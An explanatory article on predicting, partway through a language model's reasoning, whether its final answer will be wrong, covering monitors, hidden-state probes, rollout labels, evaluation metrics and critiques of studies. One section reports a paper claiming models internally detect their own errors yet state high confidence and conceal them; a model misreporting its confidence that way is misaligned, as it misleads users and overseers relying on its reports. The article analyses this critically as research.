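# Forecasting that a language model's reasoning will end wrong before it finishes, and acting on the forecast

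## What a forecast of reasoning failure is

Forecasting reasoning failure means estimating, while a language model is still working on a problem, how likely its final answer is to be wrong. The models discussed here write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often write tens of thousands of tokens (words or fragments of words) first, as Feng, Kempe and colleagues note in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025). The reasoning trace is the text a model generates in one attempt before its final answer. If the model is an agent, meaning it also calls tools such as a search engine, the trace includes those calls and their results.

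A monitor runs alongside the model as it reasons. After each step, it takes only the trace so far, called the prefix, and outputs a risk score between 0 and 1. A warning signal is any quantity the monitor computes from the prefix to make its forecast.

### How a trace goes wrong

In an invented problem, a teacher buys 9 packs of pens, some with 6 pens and some with 10, and gets 70 pens in all. How many packs of 10 did she buy? The right answer is 4. In this example, a hypothetical model writes the six steps below and then answers 2, while a hypothetical monitor scores each prefix.

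| Step | What the model writes | Risk score after the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let b be the number of packs of 10. Then there are 9 − b packs of 6. | 0.30 |
| 2 | The pens add up to 10b + 6(9 − b) = 70. | 0.30 |
| 3 | Expanding, 10b + 54 − b = 70. | 0.45 |
| 4 | So 9b = 16, which makes b about 1.8. | 0.65 |
| 5 | Wait, the number of packs has to be whole. | 0.55 |
| 6 | The nearest whole number is 2. | 0.90 |

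The model makes its mistake in step 3, where it writes six times −b as −b instead of −6b. At step 5 it could have gone back and found the mistake, which is why the score dips there, but it rounds instead.

The model wrote all this one token at a time. To choose a token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, the hidden state. The two models that Azaria and Mitchell studied in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023) have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers apiece, so about 131,000 numbers per token. From the last layer the model computes a score $z_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

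$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/\gamma}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/\gamma}}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. A program then samples the next token, meaning it draws the token at random with these probabilities.

Suppose only two tokens have a real chance of following "10b + 54 −": "6", with a score of 2, and "b", with a score of 1. At temperature 1, the model writes the correct "6" 73% of the time and the incorrect "b" 27% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the error rate falls to 12%. So the same model can get the same problem right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Once the wrong token is in the text, the model continues from it. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that opens "Pluto is the smallest", which is hard to finish truthfully. GPT-4 finished it with a falsehood.

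A monitor can draw on the wording of the prefix, on the token probabilities or on the hidden states. For hidden states the usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns from them while the model itself stays unchanged. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the numbers in one hidden state $h$ and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

$$\text{risk} = \sigma(w \cdot h + c), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

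Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ until hidden states from traces that ended wrong tend to get high scores.

One can also interrupt the model and make it answer at once. This gives a trial answer, which might be 4 after step 2 and 2 after step 4. Another option is to let the model finish many times from the same prefix. Each sampled continuation is a rollout, and the share of rollouts that end correctly estimates the continuation value, the probability that a continuation from that prefix ends in a correct answer. If 7 of 10 rollouts from step 2 reach the answer 4, the estimated continuation value is 0.7 and the ideal risk score there is 0.3, even though this trace goes on to fail. A forecaster that reported 0.99 after step 2 would be right about this trace only by luck.

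### Three tasks that resemble it

Judging a finished answer is easier, because there is an answer to check. Two packs of 10 and seven packs of 6 make 62 pens, not 70, so the pen trace failed. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built a judge of this sort in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. The verifier made a prediction after every token, which they found harder and noisier than judging the whole solution, though it eventually ranked solutions better. These predictions were close to forecasts of failure, but the team used them only to rank completed solutions.

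Another line of research looks for the wrong step after the fact. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro label each segment of a trace as valid or invalid, and people checked the labels. *ARBOR* (2026) locates failures in long traces by tracking the state of the reasoning. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines a live version of step-checking, online prefix verification, in which a learner must decide whether the latest step follows validly from the steps before it. Whether a step is valid is a different question from whether the trace will fail. Step 4 of the pen trace, "9b = 16", follows from step 3, so a step-checker should accept it even though a forecaster should raise its score. A model can also make a mistake and later repair it, so a step-checker should reject the mistaken step even though the trace may still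 end correctly.

One can also predict how hard a problem is before any reasoning starts. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) trained models to output the probability of answering a given question correctly, from the question alone. The paper calls this P(IK), where IK stands for "I know". This probability is the same for every attempt at the problem, so it cannot identify the attempt with the slip in step 3. A monitor may rely on difficulty without its builders noticing, since hard problems produce more failures.

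### How to score a forecast

The most common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing trace gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Take three failures with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two successes with scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one failure and one success, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give 0.5 on average. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) calls the figure pooled AUROC when the traces come from many problems. Within-problem AUROC compares only failed and successful attempts by the same model at the same problem.

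AUROC measures how well a forecast ranks traces, but it doesn't determine the threshold for raising an alarm. Once a threshold is set, other metrics matter. Suppose 400 of 1,000 traces would fail, and the alarm goes off on 300 of those and on 60 of the 600 that would succeed.

- Precision is the share of alarms that are right: 300 of 360, or 83%.
- Recall is the share of failures that set off the alarm: 300 of 400, or 75%.
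- The false-alarm rate is the share of would-be successes that the alarm flags: 60 of 600, or 10%.

Precision depends heavily on how often the model fails, so a monitor that does well on a hard benchmark can raise mostly false alarms on ordinary work. Suppose the same monitor is used on easier problems, where only 100 traces in 1,000 fail, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. It catches 75 failures but also flags 90 successes, so its precision drops to 45%.

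Lead time is the fraction of the trace that remains after the first alarm. With a threshold of 0.6, the alarm on the pen trace goes off after step 4 of 6, so the lead time is one third. A monitor that waited until step 6 would be right more often but would save almost no computation.

Calibration is agreement between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 50 prefixes with a score of 0.8, about 40 should end in failure. If only 30 do, the gap is 0.2. Averaging such gaps over groups of forecasts gives the expected calibration error, or ECE. Kadavath and colleagues use ten groups of equal size. They also report the Brier score, the average squared distance between forecast and outcome. For a forecast of 0.8, the squared distance is 0.04 if the trace fails and 0.64 if it succeeds. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25. Good ranking does not guarantee calibration. Halving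 every score in the AUROC example leaves AUROC at 0.83, but anyone who reads the halved scores as probabilities will be misled.

### Where the idea came from

In 2022 and 2023, researchers studied whether a model carries information about its own correctness. Kadavath and colleagues had models with up to 52 billion parameters rate their own finished answers, and trained the P(IK) predictor on 30 sampled answers per question. Its AUROC was 0.86 on trivia questions and, after training on trivia alone, 0.62 on grade-school maths. In a side experiment close to forecasting from partial reasoning, they added part of a worked solution to the question as a hint, and P(IK) generally rose as the hint got longer. Hints from the model's own failed attempts got lower scores than good hints, though their scores were still somewhat too high.

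In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) searched models' activations, without using labels, for a direction in which a statement and its negation get opposite truth values. They used it to answer yes-no questions about 4% more accurately than the models did when asked directly. Azaria and Mitchell used labels to train their classifier. On topics it had not seen in training, it distinguished true statements from false ones with 71% to 83% accuracy, depending on the model. These studies tested single statements or questions, so they don't show that a model's state halfway through a derivation predicts how the derivation will end.

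In *Adaptive Inference-Time Compute*, Manvi, Singh and Ermon (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer "Would you do better if you started over?" partway through its own output. This let them drop 50% to 75% of samples early with little loss of quality. *Knowing Before Saying* (Afzal, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) defined the task of predicting, before a chain of thought is complete, whether it will succeed. Their probes were 60% to 76% accurate before the model had generated a single token, where guessing gives 50%. At that point a probe has only the problem to go on, so it can't be detecting errors in the reasoning.

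Those traces were at most 512 tokens long. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, instead studied models that reason at length and often state several intermediate answers. Their probes predicted whether those answers were correct with an AUROC mostly above 0.7, and could partly predict correctness before the model had written the answer.

Researchers have since made the forecast earlier in the reasoning. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.76 from hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning, among traces that had not yet stated an answer. A classifier given the prompt and the same 48 tokens as text reached 0.64. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), the hidden state at the first step gave 0.79, compared with 0.80 for the full trace. Both samples are small (45 wrong answers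 and 89 cases, respectively), so the second decimal place means little.

### Why length matters, and what a warning is for

Forecasting is useful because wrong traces tend to be long. Feng and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models and compared traces only with others for the same question, so that differences in question difficulty could not explain the result. For most of the models, shorter traces were more often correct, most consistently on the harder maths questions. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) likewise found that total token count was the strongest predictor of a wrong answer among the features it tested.

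How much accuracy falls on long traces depends on the model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sorted traces on competition maths problems into tenths by length. In the longest tenth, DeepSeek-R1 was right 44% of the time, down from a peak of 93%, and a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it was right 24% of the time, down from 91%. Some of that drop may come from the cap of 8,192 tokens, which can cut a trace off before it reaches an answer. Qwen3-30B-Thinking hardly showed the effect. It was right 84% of the time in its longest tenth, more often than in the six tenths before it. A rule that treats every long trace as a failing one would therefore work on some models but wrongly flag many correct traces on others. It would also flag a trace only after the model had used the tokens.

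The mistake itself often comes much earlier. Zhu and colleagues found that over 85% of failure onsets came in the first 30% of the trace, and that wrong traces then continued for many plausible-looking steps. They studied one small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, so the exact share may not carry over to others. But *Re²* (2026) reports a similar pattern. For most wrong responses, a model that continued from just the first 20% was significantly less accurate than one that started fresh. Most of the computation in a wrong trace therefore tends to come after the mistake. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) contrasts 10,000 tokens of circular reasoning that end in a timeout with a trace that settles on an answer after 4,000. An alarm that stopped the circular trace at token 2,000 would save 8,000 tokens, but even a perfectly accurate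 alarm at token 9,500 would save only 500.

A useful warning must be correct, come early enough to change the outcome, and lead to a better action than leaving the model alone. Accuracy does not guarantee the last of these. The clearest evidence comes from tool-using agents. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a critic that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When the critic predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning message. On a question-answering benchmark, this cut one agent's success rate from 64% to between 35% and 39%, while another agent lost at most 4 points. Interventions lower the success rate when they ruin more tasks than they rescue. For example, if 40 of 100 tasks would fail, and interrupting rescues 5 of them but ruins 15 of the 60 that would have succeeded,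 the success rate falls by 10 points.

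## Deciding which failure to forecast and labelling partial traces

A monitor learns from labelled prefixes. The final answer gives only one label for a whole trace, so whoever trains the monitor must decide how to label the prefixes. They can copy the final outcome to every step, estimate the continuation value with rollouts, have a judge mark the first invalid step, or record whether the trace finishes within its token budget. These methods require very different amounts of resources and train the monitor to predict very different things.

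### Four ways to label a prefix

Copying the final outcome is cheap, because someone only has to grade one answer per trace. In the pen trace, all six steps get the label "wrong", even the first two, which contain no mistake. With enough data this does less harm than one might expect. Suppose that a share $q$ of the traces passing through some state end correctly, and that the monitor gives that state a chance of success $c$. Under the usual logarithmic loss, its average loss there is

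$$-q\log c-(1-q)\log(1-c),$$

which is smallest when $c=q$. The monitor can therefore learn the continuation value even though no single label contains it. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove a general version of this, with one condition: the hidden states that the monitor reads must retain everything in the prefix that bears on the outcome. They did not test whether real hidden states do. In practice almost no long prefix occurs twice, so the monitor has to generalize from prefixes that resemble one another, and the easiest resemblance to learn may be that they come from equally hard problems.

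Rollouts estimate the continuation value $V_t$ of the prefix ending at step $t$, one prefix at a time, which takes a lot of compute. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, ran 8 rollouts from each of nearly a million steps, using about 23,040 A100 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 seconds per rollout. Longer traces take more compute to label. If a trace has 20 prefixes and each gets 8 rollouts half as long as the trace, labelling it takes 80 times as many tokens as writing it did. The estimates are also noisy. When the true value is 0.5, the standard error is about 0.18 with 8 rollouts and 0.09 with 32. They also depend on which model writes the rollouts. When Yang and colleagues labelled the same solutions with two different models, only 79% of the steps got the same label, and agreement was lower on longer solutions.

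*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) reports that rollout labels deviate greatly from human labels, whatever the model's capability and the number of rollouts. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), step-scoring models trained on rollout labels were worse at finding erroneous steps than models trained on labels from people or an LLM judge, although the rollout dataset was the largest. This disagreement with human labels is a defect for a step-checker, but much of it isn't for a forecaster, because a mistaken step from which the model usually recovers should get a high continuation value.

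A judge, human or machine, reads the finished trace and marks where it first goes wrong, which in the pen trace is step 3. The judge also needs a rule for labelling the later steps. Yang and colleagues count a step as wrong if it builds on a mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach. Having a model read each trace once takes far less compute than rollouts, but human labelling is slow. Annotators for *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) went through 1,236 traces, averaging 4,418 tokens, section by section.

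Judges are also unreliable on long traces, at least those of tool-using agents. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two people mark the first mistake in each agent run and a third settle disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on the step (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.73). The best of six frontier models found the human-labelled step in only 27% of software-engineering runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Some human labels also rely partly on models. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) saw three models' suggestions before naming the step that caused an agent's failure, and they were not required to rerun the agent to check whether changing that step would have changed the outcome.

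A monitor trained on first mistakes learns to detect mistakes, but not every mistake makes a run fail. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the cases where they had made a mistake.

The budget label needs only a token count. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, recorded a failure when a model reached 32,000 tokens without ending its reasoning. The pen trace would pass despite its wrong answer, because it finishes quickly. Of the failed traces, 94% contained a repetitive loop, so a monitor trained on this label would mostly learn to predict looping. The models always took the most probable token, which tends to encourage loops, so the share may be lower with ordinary sampling. A trace that never ends may also contain the right answer. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) studied two models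 with 60% of their weights removed. About 40% of their endless traces had already stated the correct answer, typically 12% to 13% of the way through.

### Three types of failure

A wrong answer can come from a problem the model can almost never solve, from a bad step partway through, or from bad luck at the end. Subhnil and colleagues tell these apart by using rollouts from many prefixes of the same wrong trace. Here are invented counts for the pen trace, with 10 rollouts per prefix. Step 0 is the problem before the model has written anything.

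| Prefix ends at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that end correctly | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Estimated continuation value | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Best reachable value | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

After the slip in step 3, half the rollouts still catch it. After step 4 only one does, but the remark in step 5 that the number of packs must be whole brings the value back up to 0.3. The best reachable value takes such recoveries into account. It is the highest continuation value at the current prefix or any later prefix of the same trace:

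$$V^*_t=\max_{t'\ge t}V_{t'}.$$

It can never rise as the trace goes on. Subhnil and colleagues treat a trace as lost once this number is 0.1 or less. With 16 rollouts, the most they used, one lucky success gives 0.0625 and so doesn't count as a chance of recovery. The threshold defines three types of wrong trace:

- In a capability gap, the best reachable value is at most 0.1 at step 0.
- In a mid-trace failure, it starts above 0.1 and falls to 0.1 or below at some later step. The paper calls this a PIT.
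- In a near miss, it stays above 0.1 to the end, although the trace itself ends wrong.

The pen trace is a mid-trace failure that fails at step 6. It would have been a near miss if two of the ten rollouts from step 6 had gone back and found the slip, and a capability gap if no prefix had produced more than one success. The term "capability gap" is stronger than the evidence supports, since here it means only that very few sampled continuations succeeded.

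A live monitor cannot compute the best reachable value, because it depends on what the model writes next. After step 4, for example, the model might not go on to write the remark in step 5. Subhnil and colleagues prove that no function of the prefix can recover the value exactly while it still depends on the continuation, so a live monitor can at most estimate its average over possible continuations. The three types are therefore most useful after the trace is finished, for finding out which failures a monitor catches.

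### Which failures a probe misses

Subhnil and colleagues ran this test on 35,854 hard maths problems, using two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model generated 144,000 traces of up to 16,000 tokens. About 20% of the smaller model's traces and 17% of the larger one's were wrong. They cut each wrong trace into steps of at least 400 tokens and ran 8 or 16 rollouts from about 60% of the steps.

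They then trained a "confidence probe", labelling each step with the final outcome of its trace. At each step, the probe takes hidden states from two layers and outputs the probability that the answer will be correct. On problems not seen in training, its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, slightly better than a classifier that used only features of the text, and its calibration error was below 0.03. But an alarm that goes off only when this probability drops below 0.5 misses most failures, even when the probe is given the whole trace.

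| Type of failure | Share of wrong traces, 4B | Missed, 4B | Share of wrong traces, 8B | Missed, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 72% | 53% | 80% |
| Mid-trace failure | 39% | 71% | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | 5% | 49% | 9% | 47% |

The high miss rates are compatible with good calibration. When 83% of traces succeed, a calibrated probe needs strong evidence before it puts the chance of success below one half. A higher cutoff would catch more failures but raise more false alarms.

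The cutoff doesn't explain why the probe misses mid-trace failures more often than near misses. In the 8B model, the probe gave a randomly chosen mid-trace failure a higher chance of success than a randomly chosen near miss 76% of the time. After the team controlled for trace length, answer position, problem difficulty and the best reachable value at the start, the miss rates still differed by 12.5 points. In the 4B model they differed by 3.7 points, less than the 8 points the team had set in advance as the smallest effect worth counting. One possible reason, which the study did not test, is that in a near miss the model hasn't settled on its wrong answer, and its hidden states reflect that. In a mid-trace failure almost every continuation ends wrong, so the model may look as settled as it does when it is right.

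The order reversed when the team trained another probe on the same hidden states, using rollout results as the labels for wrong traces. This probe gave the mid-trace failure a higher chance of success than the near miss only 40% of the time. Its labels favour that order because, at the last prefix tested, a near miss has by definition a continuation value above 0.1 and a mid-trace failure doesn't. The two probes also differed in other ways, including whether they could look ahead to later steps, so the labels may not account for the whole reversal. Still, the hidden states support either order, and a probe's ranking of failures depends partly on training choices.

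The confidence probe misses capability gaps and mid-trace failures about equally often. A separate classifier, which used a much wider, sparser encoding of the model's activations, could partly tell them apart. Its AUROC on the 8B model was 0.72, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used no hidden states or activations. The classifier needs a finished trace that is already known to be wrong, so it could help decide whether to try again but not when to stop.

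### Locating the failing step

A monitor that could identify the failing step would let an operator know how far to back up. Subhnil and colleagues compared several probes with a simple rule that always picks the same fraction of the way through the trace. They counted a prediction as a hit if it was within two steps of the failing step.

No single probe beat the rule. On 2,289 mid-trace failures of the 4B model, a probe trained specifically to find the failing step found it 46.3% of the time on average, compared with 46.9% for the rule, and did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. On the 8B model, the team tried only one probe, trained on rollout results, which found the failing step 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the rule. Two results suggest that the hidden states hold some information beyond length. The specialized probe and the rule disagreed on about a third of the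 traces, with each right about equally often, and averaging five such probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. Both the specialized probe and the rule require a finished trace, so this task was easier than finding the failing step while the model is still reasoning.

Two problems with the data could have hidden a better result. The first is that the labels were noisy. The team labelled some of the 4B traces twice, using separate collections of rollouts, and 84 of the 815 traces labelled as mid-trace failures in one collection had a different label in the other. With labels this inconsistent, even a perfect probe would score well below 100%, and the team thinks this is the main limitation. The second is that the stored hidden states were misaligned. The probes read each step up to 512 tokens too early, and in about half the traces the state meant for the final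 step came from an earlier one. The team did not repeat the analysis with corrected positions. The error also affects the miss rates, which use the score at the final step.

Rollouts themselves locate the failing step more accurately. A search that tested an average of 6.6 prefixes per trace came within two steps of it 80% of the time. But the search used the same rollout results that had defined the failing step, so part of that agreement is automatic.

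### When failure sets in

Studies disagree widely about when a trace goes wrong. One of the earliest estimates comes from *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, in which Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied 47 failed runs of a coding agent on real software bugs. They rebuilt the computer's state at many points in each run and let the agent continue from there, about 331 times per run. They define the decisive step as the one with the largest drop in continuation value.

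| Study | What the model was doing | What marks the failure | Where it falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Competition maths, 1.5B model | A judge finds an invalid step after a valid one | Over 85% in the first 30% of the trace |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Hard maths, 4B and 8B models | The best reachable value falls to 0.1 or below | Median at 70% (4B) and 75% (8B) |
| Shen and colleagues | Fixing software bugs, 27B agent | The largest drop in continuation value | Median at 28% of the run |

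Part of the gap comes from the definitions. In the pen trace, the first invalid step is step 3, the largest drop comes at step 4, and recovery is lost at step 6. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, provide evidence that a model can often recover from early mistakes. They used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Zhu and colleagues, on easier problems. The model was right 50.3% of the time when it started fresh and 38.3% when it continued from the first 30% of a wrong trace. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) shows failed traces from a 4-billion-parameter model in which continuations from early prefixes mostly succeed, until the success rate drops sharply and stays low.

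In agent runs, a judge's label often doesn't coincide with a loss of value. Shen and colleagues asked four frontier models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the continuation value just before and after 95 of the marked steps. The value didn't drop at 64 of them. The two newest judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs.

The choice of traces matters at least as much. The medians of 70% and 75% leave out capability gaps, which make up more than half of the wrong traces in that study. If those counted as lost at step 0, the median over all wrong traces would be 0. Zhu and colleagues did not exclude such traces, and they found a successful continuation from the last valid step in only a little over 20% of failures. Many of their traces may therefore have had little chance of success even before the first marked mistake. The rollout settings may also raise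 the 70% and 75% medians. Subhnil and colleagues stopped each rollout at 4,096 tokens, although the original traces could run to 16,000, so a solvable problem that needs a longer rollout can look like a capability gap. The traces left in the median would then tend to be those that could still recover late.

Selection can't explain why the agents fail so early, because Shen and colleagues also left out hopeless tasks. They kept only the tasks that the agent had solved in 2 to 6 of 8 attempts, which left 21 of 150. The definition isn't the main explanation either. They also measured a point of no return, after which the chance of success is below 15% with 95% confidence. This is closer to the definition Subhnil and colleagues use. It came a median of only 6 steps after the decisive step, in an agent whose runs averaged 61 steps. The kind of work probably matters. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive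 step came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. It was often the step where the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, and the agent spent much of the rest of the run acting on that diagnosis.

The 28% figure is uncertain, though. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss. When the team simulated its procedure on curves with a known largest drop, the procedure identified the exact step only 28% of the time. The step limit also makes failures look earlier. An agent restarted at step 60 of 100 has only 40 steps left, which partly explains why its chance of success falls. When the team repeated the measurements on ten runs with the full 100 steps at every restart, the decisive step moved more than three steps later in four of them. A weaker agent gave nearly the same median, 27%, but 58% of its continuations ran out of steps. With the full allowance, its decisive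 step moved later in all ten runs tested.

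## Reading the forecast from hidden states

Once each prefix has a label, the monitor can use a simple probe to predict that label from the model's hidden states. This adds very little computation, because the model produces the hidden states anyway.

### Building a probe

Building a basic probe takes six steps.

1. Collect traces. Run the model on a set of problems, grade the final answers, and label each trace 1 if it ended wrong and 0 if it ended right.
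2. Split the traces by problem, so that all attempts at one problem go into the training set or all go into the test set.
3. Choose a layer and a token. The usual token is the last one in the prefix, because its hidden state can draw on everything before it. Builders typically try many layers and keep the one that works best.
4. Standardize the hidden states. From each number, subtract its average over the training traces, then divide by its standard deviation, so that numbers on a large scale don't dominate.
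5. Fit the weights.
6. Test the probe on the held-out problems at fixed token counts, such as 50, 150 and 300 tokens into the trace.

In step 5, trace $i$ gets the risk score $r_i=\sigma(w\cdot\tilde h_i+c)$, where $\tilde h_i$ is its standardized hidden state. With $N$ training traces and labels $y_i$, training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $c$ that minimize

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log r_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-r_i)\big]+\frac{1}{2C}\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

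A failing trace adds 0.11 to the sum if its score is 0.9, 0.69 if its score is 0.5 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most. The last term penalizes large weights, and a smaller $C$ makes the penalty stronger. The penalty is necessary because probes usually have far more weights than training traces. With 3,584 weights and 200 traces, some choice of weights will almost always separate the failures from the successes perfectly, even with shuffled labels, but those weights are useless on new problems.

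Splitting the training and test data by problem matters because attempts at the same problem produce similar hidden states, so a probe can identify a problem from its training data and predict that problem's usual outcome. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all the states from one question in the same split for this reason. When Subhnil and colleagues split by trace instead, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with a training trace, but the AUROC rose by less than 0.01. One of the 4B results changed more. After controls for trace length, problem difficulty and two other variables, the difference in miss rates between mid-trace failures and near misses was 8.5 points instead of 3.7, which would have exceeded the team's 8-point minimum. Even when the data is split by problem, a probe can still learn what hard problems look like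 in general, and ruling that out requires a within-problem test.

Testing a probe at fixed token counts matters because a live monitor has no access to the trace's final length. Many studies instead test at 10%, 20% or 40% of the finished trace. At the 40% mark, a 10,000-token trace has run for 4,000 tokens and a 1,000-token trace for only 400. Long traces fail more often, so a probe that detects only how many tokens came before can do well on such a test.

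Testing the code on inputs whose correct result is known also helps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* tested its probes of agents with a feature that encodes the outcome, which should give an AUROC near 1, and with random noise and shuffled labels, which should give about 0.5.

### A probe with an AUROC of 0.95

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For each of nine models, Yuan, Su and colleagues trained a probe on the hidden state of the last token of finished traces from 100 maths problems, one trace per problem. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-3B was 0.95. The model's own confidence ratings were high either way, averaging 4.55 out of 5 on wrong traces and 4.87 on correct ones. The hidden state at the first reasoning step gave an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier given only the text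 of that step reached 0.59. The team concluded that models detect their own errors and conceal them.

The results for the other models vary a lot. Cross-validation here means dividing the 100 problems into five parts and scoring each part with a probe trained on the other four.

| Model | Correct answers | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, 200 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
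| Qwen2.5-3B | 53% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 39% | 0.94 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62% | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 76% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46% | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 0.76 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53% | 0.96 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 33% | 0.98 | – |

Five models score above 0.9 in cross-validation, but the team tested only two of them on new problems, and one of those fell to 0.72. The cross-validation scores are also somewhat inflated, because the team reported the score of whichever layer did best. With only 100 traces, the best of many layers will score well partly by luck.

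The accuracy column is also odd, because the 72B model gets half as many problems right as the 14B model. A likely reason is that the team capped the reasoning at 512 tokens (1,024 in some runs), so a model that writes at length may run out of tokens before it answers. A trace cut off mid-calculation ends in a very different hidden state from one that ends by stating an answer, so some of these probes may mainly detect truncation. The paper doesn't report how many traces hit the cap, so it's hard to tell how much this matters.

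The first-step claim is based on 89 traces of the 3B model, on which the full-trace probe scores only 0.80, not 0.95. The share of full-trace performance that Yuan and colleagues report for the first step, 98%, is high partly because full-trace performance is unusually low on these traces. The 95% confidence interval for the first-step figure runs from 0.63 to 0.84, with a lower end close to the text classifier's 0.59. The paper also gives a sample size of 200 for the comparison with text but reports the same probe AUROC to three decimals, so it's unclear whether both classifiers were tested on the same traces. For the DeepSeek model, the only one in the table trained to reason at length, the first-step figure is 0.69.

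A probe trained on maths scored only 0.54 to 0.55 on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, so the probes don't seem to detect a general marker of error. The team also couldn't use the signal to make the models reason better.

### How strong is the text classifier?

A model computes its hidden states from the text so far, so anything in them can in principle be recovered from the text, if only by running the same model on it. When a probe beats a text classifier, the classifier has missed information that the text contains.

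The text classifier in that study was weak. It counted the words in the first step, gave more weight to rare ones, and fitted a logistic regression, so it ignored word order and could not do arithmetic. In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked how much milk 52 cows give in a week if each gives 5 litres a day. It works out 260 litres a day, multiplies by 30 instead of 7, and rates its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gives this trace a risk score of 0.93. A classifier that counts words cannot find the mistake, but anyone who knows how many days are in a week can find it by reading the trace, so the paper is wrong to present it as an error with no surface-level cue.

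Subhnil and colleagues compared their confidence probe with a better text classifier that used eleven features of the finished trace, including the number and average length of its sentences, the position of the final answer, and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. They fitted the classifier once with logistic regression and once with boosted decision trees, which can pick up thresholds and combinations of features.

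| Classifier | AUROC, 4B model | AUROC, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven text features, logistic regression | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Eleven text features, boosted trees | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Confidence probe on hidden states | 0.81 | 0.81 |

Before testing, the team decided that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if it beat the best text classifier by 0.05. The probe failed because it beat the boosted trees by only 0.04, but it would have passed if the best text classifier had been logistic regression, which it beat by 0.06 to 0.07. Whether the same probe passes therefore depends on how good the text classifier is.

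The hidden states still helped, since the AUROC rose by 0.03 to 0.04 when the team gave the boosted trees the probe's score as a twelfth feature. The probe's stored hidden states also came from slightly too early in the text, which may have hurt its performance. The eleven features, however, don't capture whether any step is correct, and a classifier that checked the mathematics could narrow the gap further.

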